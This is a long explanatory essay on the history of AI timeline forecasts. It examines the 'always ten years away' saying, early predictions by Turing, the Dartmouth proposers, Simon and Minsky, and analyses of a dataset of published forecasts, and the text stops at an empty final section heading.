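# Is AI always ten years away? Slow progress, shifting definitions and the record of forecasts

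## What does it mean to say that AI is always ten years away?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that aims to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. From the field's first years in the 1950s, some researchers wanted to build a machine that could do all the intellectual work a person can do, rather than just play chess or prove theorems. They predicted when it would arrive, as many journalists, futurists and businesspeople have done since. Many of those dates passed without such a machine, which gave rise to the joke that AI is always ten years away. People also tell it with twenty or thirty years.

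### Where the saying comes from

It is hard to establish who first said it of AI, but the ten-year version was in print by January 2012. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, had spoken at a conference on the Singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence outstrips human intelligence and change becomes too fast to follow. He ended his Scientific American column about the event, *In the Year 9595*, with the forecast that "we are 10 years away ... and always will be." The joke was strictly about the Singularity, and Shermer did not quite mean "never", since earlier in the column he guessed that AI matching human intelligence was centuries away.

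The complaint behind the joke is older. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and then conceded in a parenthesis that, as Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already. Vinge's response was a good one. He named the problem, a "relative-time ambiguity", and tied himself to the calendar: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (A few paragraphs later in the same essay, the thirty years have become twenty.)

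The version with the longest history is probably twenty years. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that when computers were new, in the 1940s, people often expected machines with general intelligence in about twenty years, and that futurists still put them a couple of decades away when he was writing. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or roughly 13 to 30 years. Luke Muehlhauser, who tracked down many old forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found Good's guess and also a 1970 report in *Life* magazine that AI researchers commonly said they needed 15 years. The *Life* report is doubtful, because researchers who dealt with its author accused him of making up quotations. The most careful version, which Armstrong and Sotala (2012) call a "folk theorem"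 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They found some support for it in a collection of published forecasts.

People make the same joke about other things that keep not arriving. In *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, Popik reports that the physicist Robert Park told *BusinessWeek* in 1990 that people had been saying this about fusion power. Popik gives an older saying, that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be, as the model. There is also a version about soccer in America. Because the joke is a stock one, its popularity is no evidence about AI in particular.

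### What the forecasts are forecasts of

*Human-level AI* is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can. Most early forecasts were loosely about this. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a later name for roughly the same target. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 1997 as the probable date of its first use, by Mark Gubrud, in a discussion of fully automated military production. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus said in the Preposterous Universe podcast episode *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense* that the term is new but the idea is old. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala recommended "AGI" as the less ambiguous term, but it now has several competing definitions, so anyone who calls AGI near or far has to say which one they mean.

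"Human-level" AI can be defined in many ways. In a companion study on when advanced AI might arrive, Muehlhauser suggested a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. He added that a person who cares about jobs might instead ask for 70% of occupations, a year of training and the same cost as a human worker. A person who worries about losing control of AI might ask only about a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, but want the machine to equal the top tenth of workers at any price. These machines could arrive many years apart. He complained that forecasters rarely specify their target so closely, which means that two people who both answer "twenty years" may be predicting different things.

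He also noticed that machines improve unevenly, so with any such threshold, a machine that reaches human level in the last occupation on the list will probably be far better than people in many of the others. For years before that, observers will be able to call the same machine superhuman or incomplete and be right either way, depending on which occupations they consider.

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when human-level AI, or something like it, will exist. The *forecast distance* is the number of years between making the forecast and the predicted date. Vinge's 1993 range of 2005 to 2030 gives a distance of 12 to 37 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a person. That date was 17 years away when Armstrong and Sotala quoted him in 2012, but the same prediction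 made in 2026 has a distance of three years.

### Three claims in one joke

"Always ten years away" combines three claims: that forecasts keep putting AI the same number of years away, that past forecasts failed, and that today's forecasts will therefore fail too. Any of these can be true while another is false, though people tend to accept or reject all three together.

In this invented example, somebody makes one forecast every twenty years, and the forecasts follow one of three patterns. Each cell gives the predicted date, with the forecast distance in brackets.

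| Forecast made in | Fixed date | Constant distance | Growing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2040 (80 years) | 1980 (20 years) | 1965 (5 years) |
| 1980 | 2040 (60 years) | 2000 (20 years) | 1990 (10 years) |
| 2000 | 2040 (40 years) | 2020 (20 years) | 2015 (15 years) |
| 2020 | 2040 (20 years) | 2040 (20 years) | 2040 (20 years) |

The bottom row is the same in every column, so a person who heard only the newest forecast, "twenty years", could not tell which history preceded it.

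If the forecast date is fixed, the distance shrinks by a year every year. No forecast in that column has failed so far, and the joke would be wrong about such a field. If the distance is constant, the date moves a year later every year, which is how Bostrom describes the real history of AI. Three of the four forecasts in that column have already failed, assuming the machine has not been built. If the distance grows, the date moves 25 years later for every 20 that pass, so the joke understates the problem. Park made a similar remark about fusion in 1990, saying that the thirty years now seemed to be sixty.

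Saying that a predicted date keeps being pushed back is a weaker complaint than saying it never gets any closer, because a date can slip and still get closer. Popik records an internet exchange from 2006 in which one person repeats that fusion is 40 years away and always will be, and another objects that it was 40 years away thirty years ago and is only 25 away now. On those figures, the expected date had slipped from 2016 to 2031. The original forecast had failed, but the date had slipped by only half a year per year, and at that pace fusion would arrive in about 2056.

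Averages can hide the difference. In the constant-distance column, the median distance is 20 years, but the median date is 2010, which has already passed. "The median forecast is twenty years" could mean twenty years from when each forecaster was speaking or twenty years from now, and only the first meaning is relevant to the joke.

The table also shows that the claim about distance is separate from the claim about failure. The forecasts in the growing-distance column failed even though their distance did not stay constant. If everyone in the constant-distance column had said a hundred years instead of twenty, the distance would still have been constant, but no forecast would have come due before 2060. The real record has the same limitation to a lesser extent. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failures by 2012 among 95 dated forecasts, so most of the dates still lay ahead. Nor has every expectation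 about AI come to nothing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in a trade magazine that AI had repeatedly inspired great expectations, and that "sometimes it delivers".

The remaining claim, and the one people want from the joke, is that past failure implies future failure. Muehlhauser reports meeting a moderate version of it, that because there was too much hype before, today's projections are probably too optimistic. That suspicion is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than "always will be". Armstrong and Sotala, who were hard on the forecasters, concluded instead that people should be much less certain about any AI timeline, which makes room for earlier dates as well as later ones. Bostrom adds that some people's premature predictions do not show that AI is impossible.

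A record of failed forecasts cannot by itself show whether a technology is late or will never arrive. If a technology is hard and people start naming dates early, then until it arrives, every forecast will either have failed or not yet have come due. The same is true of a technology that never arrives. The failures can still lower confidence in the people who made the forecasts, and in others who reason as they did. Forecasts that something will never happen also have a poor history. Armstrong and Sotala open their discussion of types of prediction with a Boeing engineer's remark that there would never be a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people.

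### Three explanations

Suppose that the pattern is at least partly real. What would produce it? There are three main candidates, and they don't exclude one another.

The plainest reading is that progress was slower than people expected because, in Bostrom's view, building intelligent machines turned out to be harder than the pioneers foresaw. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" helps explain the mistake. People are fairly good at estimating how long a large amount of known work will take, at least when it is somebody else's project. They are bad at estimating when somebody will have a new idea, and mathematicians seldom even try to predict when a famous open problem will be solved. A forecaster who thinks AI needs only grind, when it still needs several insights, will name a date that is too early, and may do the same again after each disappointment. John McCarthy,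 one of the founders of the field, recognized by 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. In an article from that year, which Muehlhauser found, he put the recipe at 1.7 Einsteins to 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins coming first, and estimated that it would take five to 500 years.

Another possible explanation is that the meaning of "AI" changed. In *Quote*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, O'Toole (2024) looked into a line that several books attribute to McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Getting computers to do symbolic algebra and calculus, for example, was once a goal of AI research, but researchers made so much progress that it stopped counting as AI and became part of the study of algorithms. This tendency, called the AI effect, could make AI seem permanently absent even as machines gained new abilities. But a program that does calculus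 is not human-level AI by anyone's definition, so relabelling it doesn't explain why a forecast of human-level AI seemed to fail. The AI effect could explain that only if machines had met the forecaster's own standard and people had refused to count it.

The remaining possibility is that the forecasts reflect forecasters' habits and have little to do with AI. Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for anyone predicting radical change, because it is close enough to get attention and far enough off that a string of breakthroughs might happen in the meantime. Twenty years may also be about the time left in the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala report a less charitable version of the same suspicion, in which the expert gets credit for working on something important and runs no risk of being proved wrong while still employed. If this is right, "twenty years" carries very little information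 about machines and would mean only that the forecaster thinks AI is possible and has no idea how to build it.

These explanations can be tested because they have different consequences. If slow progress is the only cause, machines will have failed to meet the original standard by the forecast date, and experts should change their dates when research goes unexpectedly well or badly. If the meaning of "AI" changed, there should be cases in which machines met the original standard and people then declined to count it. If the cause is habit, people should also have predicted that other technologies were a similar number of years away. Muehlhauser suggested looking at old forecasts for intercontinental missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers. Even a forecast made out of habit can be correct, since someone who always says "twenty years" will be right once if the technology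 ever arrives.

### Holding the standard still

Slow progress and shifting definitions are easy to confuse because both lead people to say "that isn't real AI yet". One can tell them apart by checking whether, and when, machines met the original criterion.

Suppose a researcher predicts in 1960 that by 1980 a machine will translate a newspaper article so well that readers cannot tell it from a human translation. If a machine first does this in 2015, the forecast was 35 years late. Critics might then respond that translation never required intelligence. They may have a point, but it does not change how late the forecast was. Similarly, an enthusiast who announces human-level AI under an easier definition than the one in the original forecast has not shown that the forecast came true.

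Much of the work of checking a forecast is finding its criterion, and Armstrong and Sotala describe how to do this. Some forecasts have a clear one, such as Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, though people can still dispute the rules of the test. Others use terms of their own. To check a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, a reader must first work out from the paper what would count as one. Some claims about AI may be impossible to check. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument holds that running a program is not enough for a mind, and on some versions of the argument, a machine that behaved exactly like a person would not refute it. Armstrong and Sotala warn that, when looking for a criterion, one should not cheat by exaggerating the claims of people one dislikes or narrowing those of people one agrees with.

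Some forecasts still cannot be judged right or wrong within a useful time. McCarthy's forecast of five to 500 years, counted from 1977, does not expire until 2477.

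## What did the first AI researchers predict, and how late were they?

McCarthy gave his range of five to 500 years in 1977, after the field had had some disappointments. Earlier forecasts were bolder, and people still quote a handful from the 1950s and 1960s as proof that AI researchers have always been overconfident. They often leave out the date, the conditions or the next paragraph, and some of the forecasts read differently in full.

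### Turing's fifty years

The British mathematician Alan Turing made his forecast before the field had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the game that became the Turing test. In its first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place.

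In 1950, Alan Turing believed that by about 2000 programmers would be able to make a computer play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. This is the source of the popular rule that a machine passes the Turing test if it fools 30% of judges. The bar is quite low, because an interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time, so a machine could meet Turing's figure even if interrogators identified it more often than not.

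Turing also gave a storage figure of about a billion binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. That is some 6,000 times his figure for the Manchester computer of the day. It looks more like his estimate of what the job would need than a rule of the game, though a strict reader could refuse to count modern language models because they usually take up far more.

Turing's second forecast was that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting an argument. Checking this would take something like an opinion poll, though Turing opens the paper by calling it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll.

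Turing presented both forecasts as conjectures. His friend Robin Gandy described the paper as propaganda, according to Jack Copeland's introduction to a reprint of it. Turing's dates may have been sincere, but he was not a neutral forecaster, because he wanted philosophers and scientists to take computers seriously as more than calculators. No machine met the first forecast by 2000, and when one first did depends on whose version of the test is used.

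### The Dartmouth summer

The field got its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) sought funding for ten men to work for two months. It conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group hoped to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

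The Dartmouth proposal predicted "a significant advance" in one summer on one or more of the problems it listed, which is easy to misremember as a promise to solve AI. It gave no date for a machine that could do everything, and it called one of its own ideas, that creativity comes from adding some randomness to orderly thinking, "clearly incomplete".

Nobody can say whether that forecast came true, because the proposers did not define a significant advance. McCarthy evidently expected more than the proposal stated. He recalled in 2006 that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the participants had thought, a remark Muehlhauser found in a history of the field. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Dartmouth as one of five case studies and concludes from them that experts are generally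 overconfident. McCarthy's recollection supports that conclusion better than the proposal's cautious wording does.

The proposers also wrote that the machines of 1955 might be too slow for many higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of them. For chess, at least, they underestimated how much hardware would matter.

### Four predictions at a banquet

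Chess was the subject of the best-known early forecast. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, made it on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to the running of organisations. He gave the talk, but the content was joint work with the computer scientist Allen Newell. In the printed version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted four things within ten years:

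- A computer would be world chess champion.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics valued.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes long extracts that give the grounds for these forecasts. Simon said that computers had until then mostly solved well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known methods. Most of an executive's decisions lack this structure. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has only a vague goal and is looking for words, not numbers. Simon claimed that researchers had begun to understand how people solve such problems by heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could now program computers to do the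 same.

Simon had some evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors, and a machine at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint that a "competent judge" had found interesting. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few. He forecast that a computer would win the world chess title within a decade, but could say only that several computers knew the rudiments of the game.

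Simon also said that machines would handle the full range of problems to which people had applied their minds, but he gave no date more specific than "in a visible future". Muehlhauser guesses from the context that he meant the next few decades. Simon applied the ten-year deadline only to the four narrower tasks, never to human-level AI.

### Thirty years late at chess

Simon was not alone in 1957 in giving chess machines ten years. The day after his talk, the chess columnist of The Spectator (1957) reported that a friend expected a machine to beat the columnist easily within ten years, which is a lesser feat than winning the world title. But Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess expert who laughed at Simon's forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

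The expert was right about the next decade. In 1967, when the forecast came due, the best program could do little more than beat most casual players. Progress after that was slow but fairly steady. ChessBase, a chess software company, rates programs in 1970 at roughly 1400, the strength of a modest club player. According to *ComputerChess History*, only the best computers played at master level in the early 1980s, and by about 1990 the best ones occasionally beat top grandmasters. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, becoming, according to Scientific American, the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a six-game match.

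Deep Blue's win came 29 and a half years after the deadline. Even here the criterion needs some interpretation, because Simon had said that a computer would *be* world champion unless the rules barred it, and Deep Blue won a match without taking the official title. Simon was happy to count it. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that he said he was off by a factor of four, because he had predicted ten years and it took 40. In the *ICGA Simon obituary* (2001), from a computer-games journal, he makes the same defence but compares 30 years with ten, which confuses the delay with the whole wait.

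According to the obituary, Simon was also disappointed because Deep Blue relied essentially on brute force. He had wanted to learn from chess programs how people think, and Deep Blue met the standard he set in 1957 without helping much with that.

The optimists of 1957 were thirty years too early, but some forecasts made closer to the match were too pessimistic. In a 1989 interview, translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov answered "Ridiculous!" when asked whether a computer would one day be world champion. McDermott (1997), an AI researcher, admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that only a year before Kasparov's defeat he had told his AI students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

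The other three forecasts are much harder to date. A program that proves a mathematician's conjecture has arguably not discovered a theorem, and Simon and Newell did not say who decides whether a theorem is important. The music forecast may be too easy to meet, since Simon already had one judge who found computer music interesting on the night he spoke. It is unclear how many critics would have to like the music, or how much. It is also hard to count the psychological theories that fit the forecast, because "qualitative statements" about programs could cover any theory that compares memory to storage and retrieval.

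Simon never really apologised for his predictions. Stewart found him "unrepentant" about them in *Omni interview Herbert Simon* (1994). In a 1998 email to a philosopher and computer scientist, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon recommended reading the entire article to see why he and Newell had made the predictions. He reportedly also defended bold forecasts as a way to galvanise the field, and Gandy said something similar of Turing.

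### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Of the early forecasts, this comes closest to predicting human-level AI. People usually quote only that claim, but in the same passage, which Muehlhauser reproduces, Simon said that comparative advantage would decide how people and machines divided the work. He expected people to keep the greatest advantage in tasks such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face.

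Comparative advantage depends on who is *relatively* better at something. Suppose that in an hour a machine can type 100 letters or dig two trenches, while a person can type ten letters or dig one trench. The machine is faster at both jobs, but it is ten times as fast at typing and only twice as fast at digging. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the machine to type and the person to dig.

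Muehlhauser doubts, because of this passage, that Simon was talking about human-level AI, but he is only partly right. In the middle of the passage, Simon predicts that by 1980 machines would be *able* to do any human work, though not that they would do all of it or do it more cheaply than people. The economic point does not contradict this prediction, because a person can keep a comparative advantage over a machine that is better at everything. The technical forecast failed in 1980 and remains unmet in 2026, since "any work" includes manual work.

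Simon was better at predicting how people and machines would share work than at predicting what machines would be able to do. In another essay from 1960, he imagined the corporation of 1985 and wrote that people's advantage would lie in flexible problem-solving, in their senses and hands, and in legs that could carry them over rough ground. The economist Langlois, who examines the essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), thinks its predictions held up remarkably well.

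People who quote Simon's prediction sometimes leave out its deadline. In a Communications of the ACM (a computing magazine) column on whether Simon was right "even if his timing was off", an ellipsis replaces "within twenty years". Without the deadline, no amount of delay can show the prediction to be false.

### Minsky's predictions and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, was vaguer about time. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016, but because he wrote "may", his statement wasn't strictly false.

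Muehlhauser also quotes a panel discussion from the same year. Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory. He was ready to bet that, with the right program, it could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

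In 1967, Minsky was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1987 and 1997. Machines were still nowhere near this in 1997, even though a computer beat the world chess champion that year.

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. It comes from Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, which is also the source of the doubtful "15 years" forecast. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that a few months later it would be a genius.

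Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser collected the evidence. One history of AI reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and another that he vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print. Minsky called the quotation "made up" in a later interview. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the laboratory never demonstrated the robot for Darrach because it was changing computer systems during his visit. Darrach nonetheless described Shakey hurrying from office to office. He also misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

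These are good reasons to leave the quotation out of any record of forecasts. Minsky's published views also cast doubt on it, since he would have had to shorten his estimate from a generation to a few years between 1967 and 1970. But his later account, that he had believed in "realism", is doubtful too. By "realism" he meant McCarthy's very wide range (four to 400 years in this version). The earliest endorsement of that range by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, and the range is hard to reconcile with the conviction he expressed in 1967. The 1967 text is better evidence of what Minsky thought than either Darrach's article or Minsky's memory.

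### The delays

The table gives each forecast's criterion in its original words as far as possible. It leaves out the *Life* quotation.

| Forecast | Criterion | Date predicted | Date met | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | An average interrogator has no "more than 70 per cent chance" of being right after five minutes | About 2000 | After 2000; the year depends on which test counts | Late, but no agreed figure |
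| Turing, 1950 | One can "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted" | 2000 | Cannot be judged without a survey of opinion | None can be given |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | "A significant advance" on one or more problems | Summer 1956 | Cannot be judged | None can be given |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is "the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | 1967 | May 1997, if beating the champion in a match counts | About 30 years |
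| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | No agreed date | None can be given |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | No agreed date | None can be given |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "Most theories in psychology" are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Cannot be judged | None can be given |
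| Simon, 1960 | Machines are capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Unmet | 46 years so far |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" (he died in 2016) | Not by 2016 | None can be given, because of "may" |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Few compartments of intellect" remain beyond machines | About 1987–1997 | Not by 1997; disputed since | At least 29 years, if still unmet |

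Only the chess forecast has both a fairly clear criterion and a clear date of success, so its thirty-year delay shouldn't be treated as typical. Simon's 1960 forecast is the clearest failure. Many of the others, including most of the ten-year forecasts, are too vague to judge right or wrong.

The founders also disagreed about how long it would take. Simon said twenty years for machines to do any human work and Minsky said a generation, while Good (1962) guessed 1978 for machines that would transform science. Predictions of human-level AI in ten years appear mainly in secondhand accounts. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

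### Where "always" breaks down

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and put the peak of the hype at 1956 to 1973. One reason for the early optimism was a belief about chess. According to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, many of the first researchers thought that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Anyone who believed that and predicted great chess programs within ten years was nearly predicting human-level AI within ten years.

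Even in these years there was plenty of doubt. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military value before 1980. He estimated that people would work in partnership with computers for perhaps 15 years before then, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965. In the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) explained that people often recognise a pattern without knowing how they do it, which makes it hard to write a program that does the same.

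Most early AI papers gave no timeline. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptical researchers may have had less reason than optimists to write about the subject. If so, a collection of quotations from the period will overstate how optimistic researchers were. In a 1972 survey, about three-quarters of the computer scientists who answered expected adult human-level intelligence to take more than twenty years.

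The early optimism faded over several years. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no prospect of machine translation of general scientific text in the near future, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving limits on simple neural networks, and funding for that research largely ended. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI in all but two universities.

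For about two decades after that, hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI, whether ten or twenty years away or further off. In the main collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both men reached their dates by extrapolating computer power to the point where it would match their estimates of the brain's.

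There was a great deal of excitement about AI in the 1980s, but the forecasts don't reflect it. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that capture how a specialist makes decisions in one narrow field. The first commercially successful expert system, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Companies could make money this way without anyone being close to building a machine with general intelligence.

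In a 1983 Creative Computing article, Simon described a program called Caduceus as a pretty good diagnostician in internal medicine, a far more modest claim than his claims of 1957 and 1960. The historian Daniel Crevier, who lived through the boom, remembered thinking that broad AI might still be many years away but that narrow expert systems were suddenly within reach.

Other histories describe a wider optimism. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes", so he saw the supposed winter as largely a period of growth. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, remembered the field expanding so rapidly that general intelligence seemed close, though the problems looked harder when he joined a few years later. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent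 computers", and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough.

These examples show high hopes, but few are forecasts of human-level AI. Nilsson is mostly describing funding and applications. The *Fortune* article went on to explain how hard even simple programs were, and said that many more years of work lay ahead. The Fifth Generation project is the hardest case for Muehlhauser, because it had a ten-year schedule and the word "intelligent" in its aim, although an intelligent computer could still fall far short of doing everything a person can.

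Senior researchers also worried about the hype while it was happening. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel of AI scientists, where McDermott warned that expectations were perhaps too high and might end in disaster. Crevier writes that older researchers had learned from the 1960s to be careful about what they claimed. This supports Muehlhauser's account of a chastened field, but it also limits what the missing forecasts can show, because a researcher who still privately expected human-level AI in twenty years had good reason by then not to publish that prediction.

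The count of three may be too low. Muehlhauser came across several qualifying forecasts that the collection had missed, and he suspected that a longer search would turn up many more.

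## Have published forecasts always put AI the same number of years away?

Testing whether forecasts have always put human-level AI the same number of years away requires collecting many forecasts, good and bad, and comparing how far off each one placed it. A few famous quotations are not enough. The best-known collection is the one behind the "folk theorem" that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala analysed them in 2012.

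Only 95 of the 257 predictions gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. The rest included forecasts of what would follow if such a machine existed, and arguments that nobody could ever build one. Someone who says "never" gives no number of years, so the 95 leave out the most sceptical people in the debate.

### Turning each forecast into one year

The 95 forecasts came in several forms, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and the median answer from a group of experts. Some people had predicted a machine slightly below human level or far above it. He left their dates unchanged because there were few predictions of either kind and about the same number of each.

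This method turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, 24 years after he wrote, and McCarthy's five to 500 years into 2229, which is surely not what McCarthy meant. Ambiguous phrases such as "within thirty years" are harder to convert. The phrase could be a range, which the method would put at 15 years away, or an end date 30 years away. Armstrong read extracts from the papers to settle such cases, but his choices could easily have moved a forecast into or out of a cluster around twenty years. He and Sotala published the data and encouraged readers to make their own estimates.

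### A bump at twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala divided the forecasts into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Of these, 21 expert and 13 non-expert forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years away, which is 34 of 95, or about 36%. If people had spread their forecasts evenly over the next 75 years, a ten-year band would have held about 13% of them. So even a spread would be unlikely, but the excess is large enough to take seriously.

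Still, only about a third of the 95 forecasts gave the proverbial answer. The other 61 fell outside the band. Seven forecasts named dates after 2100, and forecasts often differed from one another by fifty years.

It is also hard to tell from the bump whether the distance stayed constant over time, because it could appear if people in every decade said twenty years or if many people said so in a single decade. Armstrong and Sotala tried to investigate this by plotting the 15 forecasts that had already failed, most of which dated from before the AI winter. They thought the distances looked uncannily like those of the other forecasts, and concluded that recent forecasters might well be making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

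Fifteen forecasts are very few for comparing the shapes of graphs by eye. The failures are also a skewed sample, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date had passed by then. A 1990 forecast that put AI sixty years away could not have been among them.

### The experts who were not experts

Armstrong and Sotala also reached a harsher conclusion, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from everybody else's, but this came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. One column instead recorded whether a forecast relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a causal model or a philosophical argument. The number of forecasts with that label, 62, matched the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this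 was the mistake.

So the comparison grouped people by how they had argued for their forecasts. An AI researcher who offered a gut feeling went into the expert group, but the same researcher with a calculation could go into the non-expert group. Kurzweil, Good, Brooks and Moravec each appear in both groups for this reason. The non-experts also included the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, and the experts included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who published the doubtful Minsky quotation.

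Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so relying on expert authority and being an expert overlap a good deal, but too loosely to support a claim about expertise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the claim nine years after the correction, as part of AI forecasters' "underwhelming track record".

The cluster of forecasts at twenty years remains, because it appears when all 95 forecasts are pooled and so doesn't depend on how the forecasters are grouped. Armstrong also did a recount, which Grace published with the correction. It groups forecasters by their actual occupation, as nearly as possible, and uses a slightly wider band.

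| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong concluded that every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". (The 13% for "others" is probably one person in eight.) The total of 36% matches the original figure by coincidence, but it covers a band about one and a half times as wide, so the forecasts are less tightly bunched than in the first version of the data. Among AI researchers who did not specialise in AGI, forecasts of more than 75 years were nearly as common as forecasts of 10 to 25 years.

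The groups' forecasts now appear to differ, but that gives little reason to trust the experts, because AGI researchers and other AI researchers both know the field and still disagree. Some of the disagreement may come from who chooses to work on AGI, since a person who thinks it is a century away has less reason to make a career of it. Armstrong and Sotala had another argument for distrusting expert timelines, which the spreadsheet error does not affect. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI almost never get that feedback.

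### What happened when AI Impacts cleaned the data

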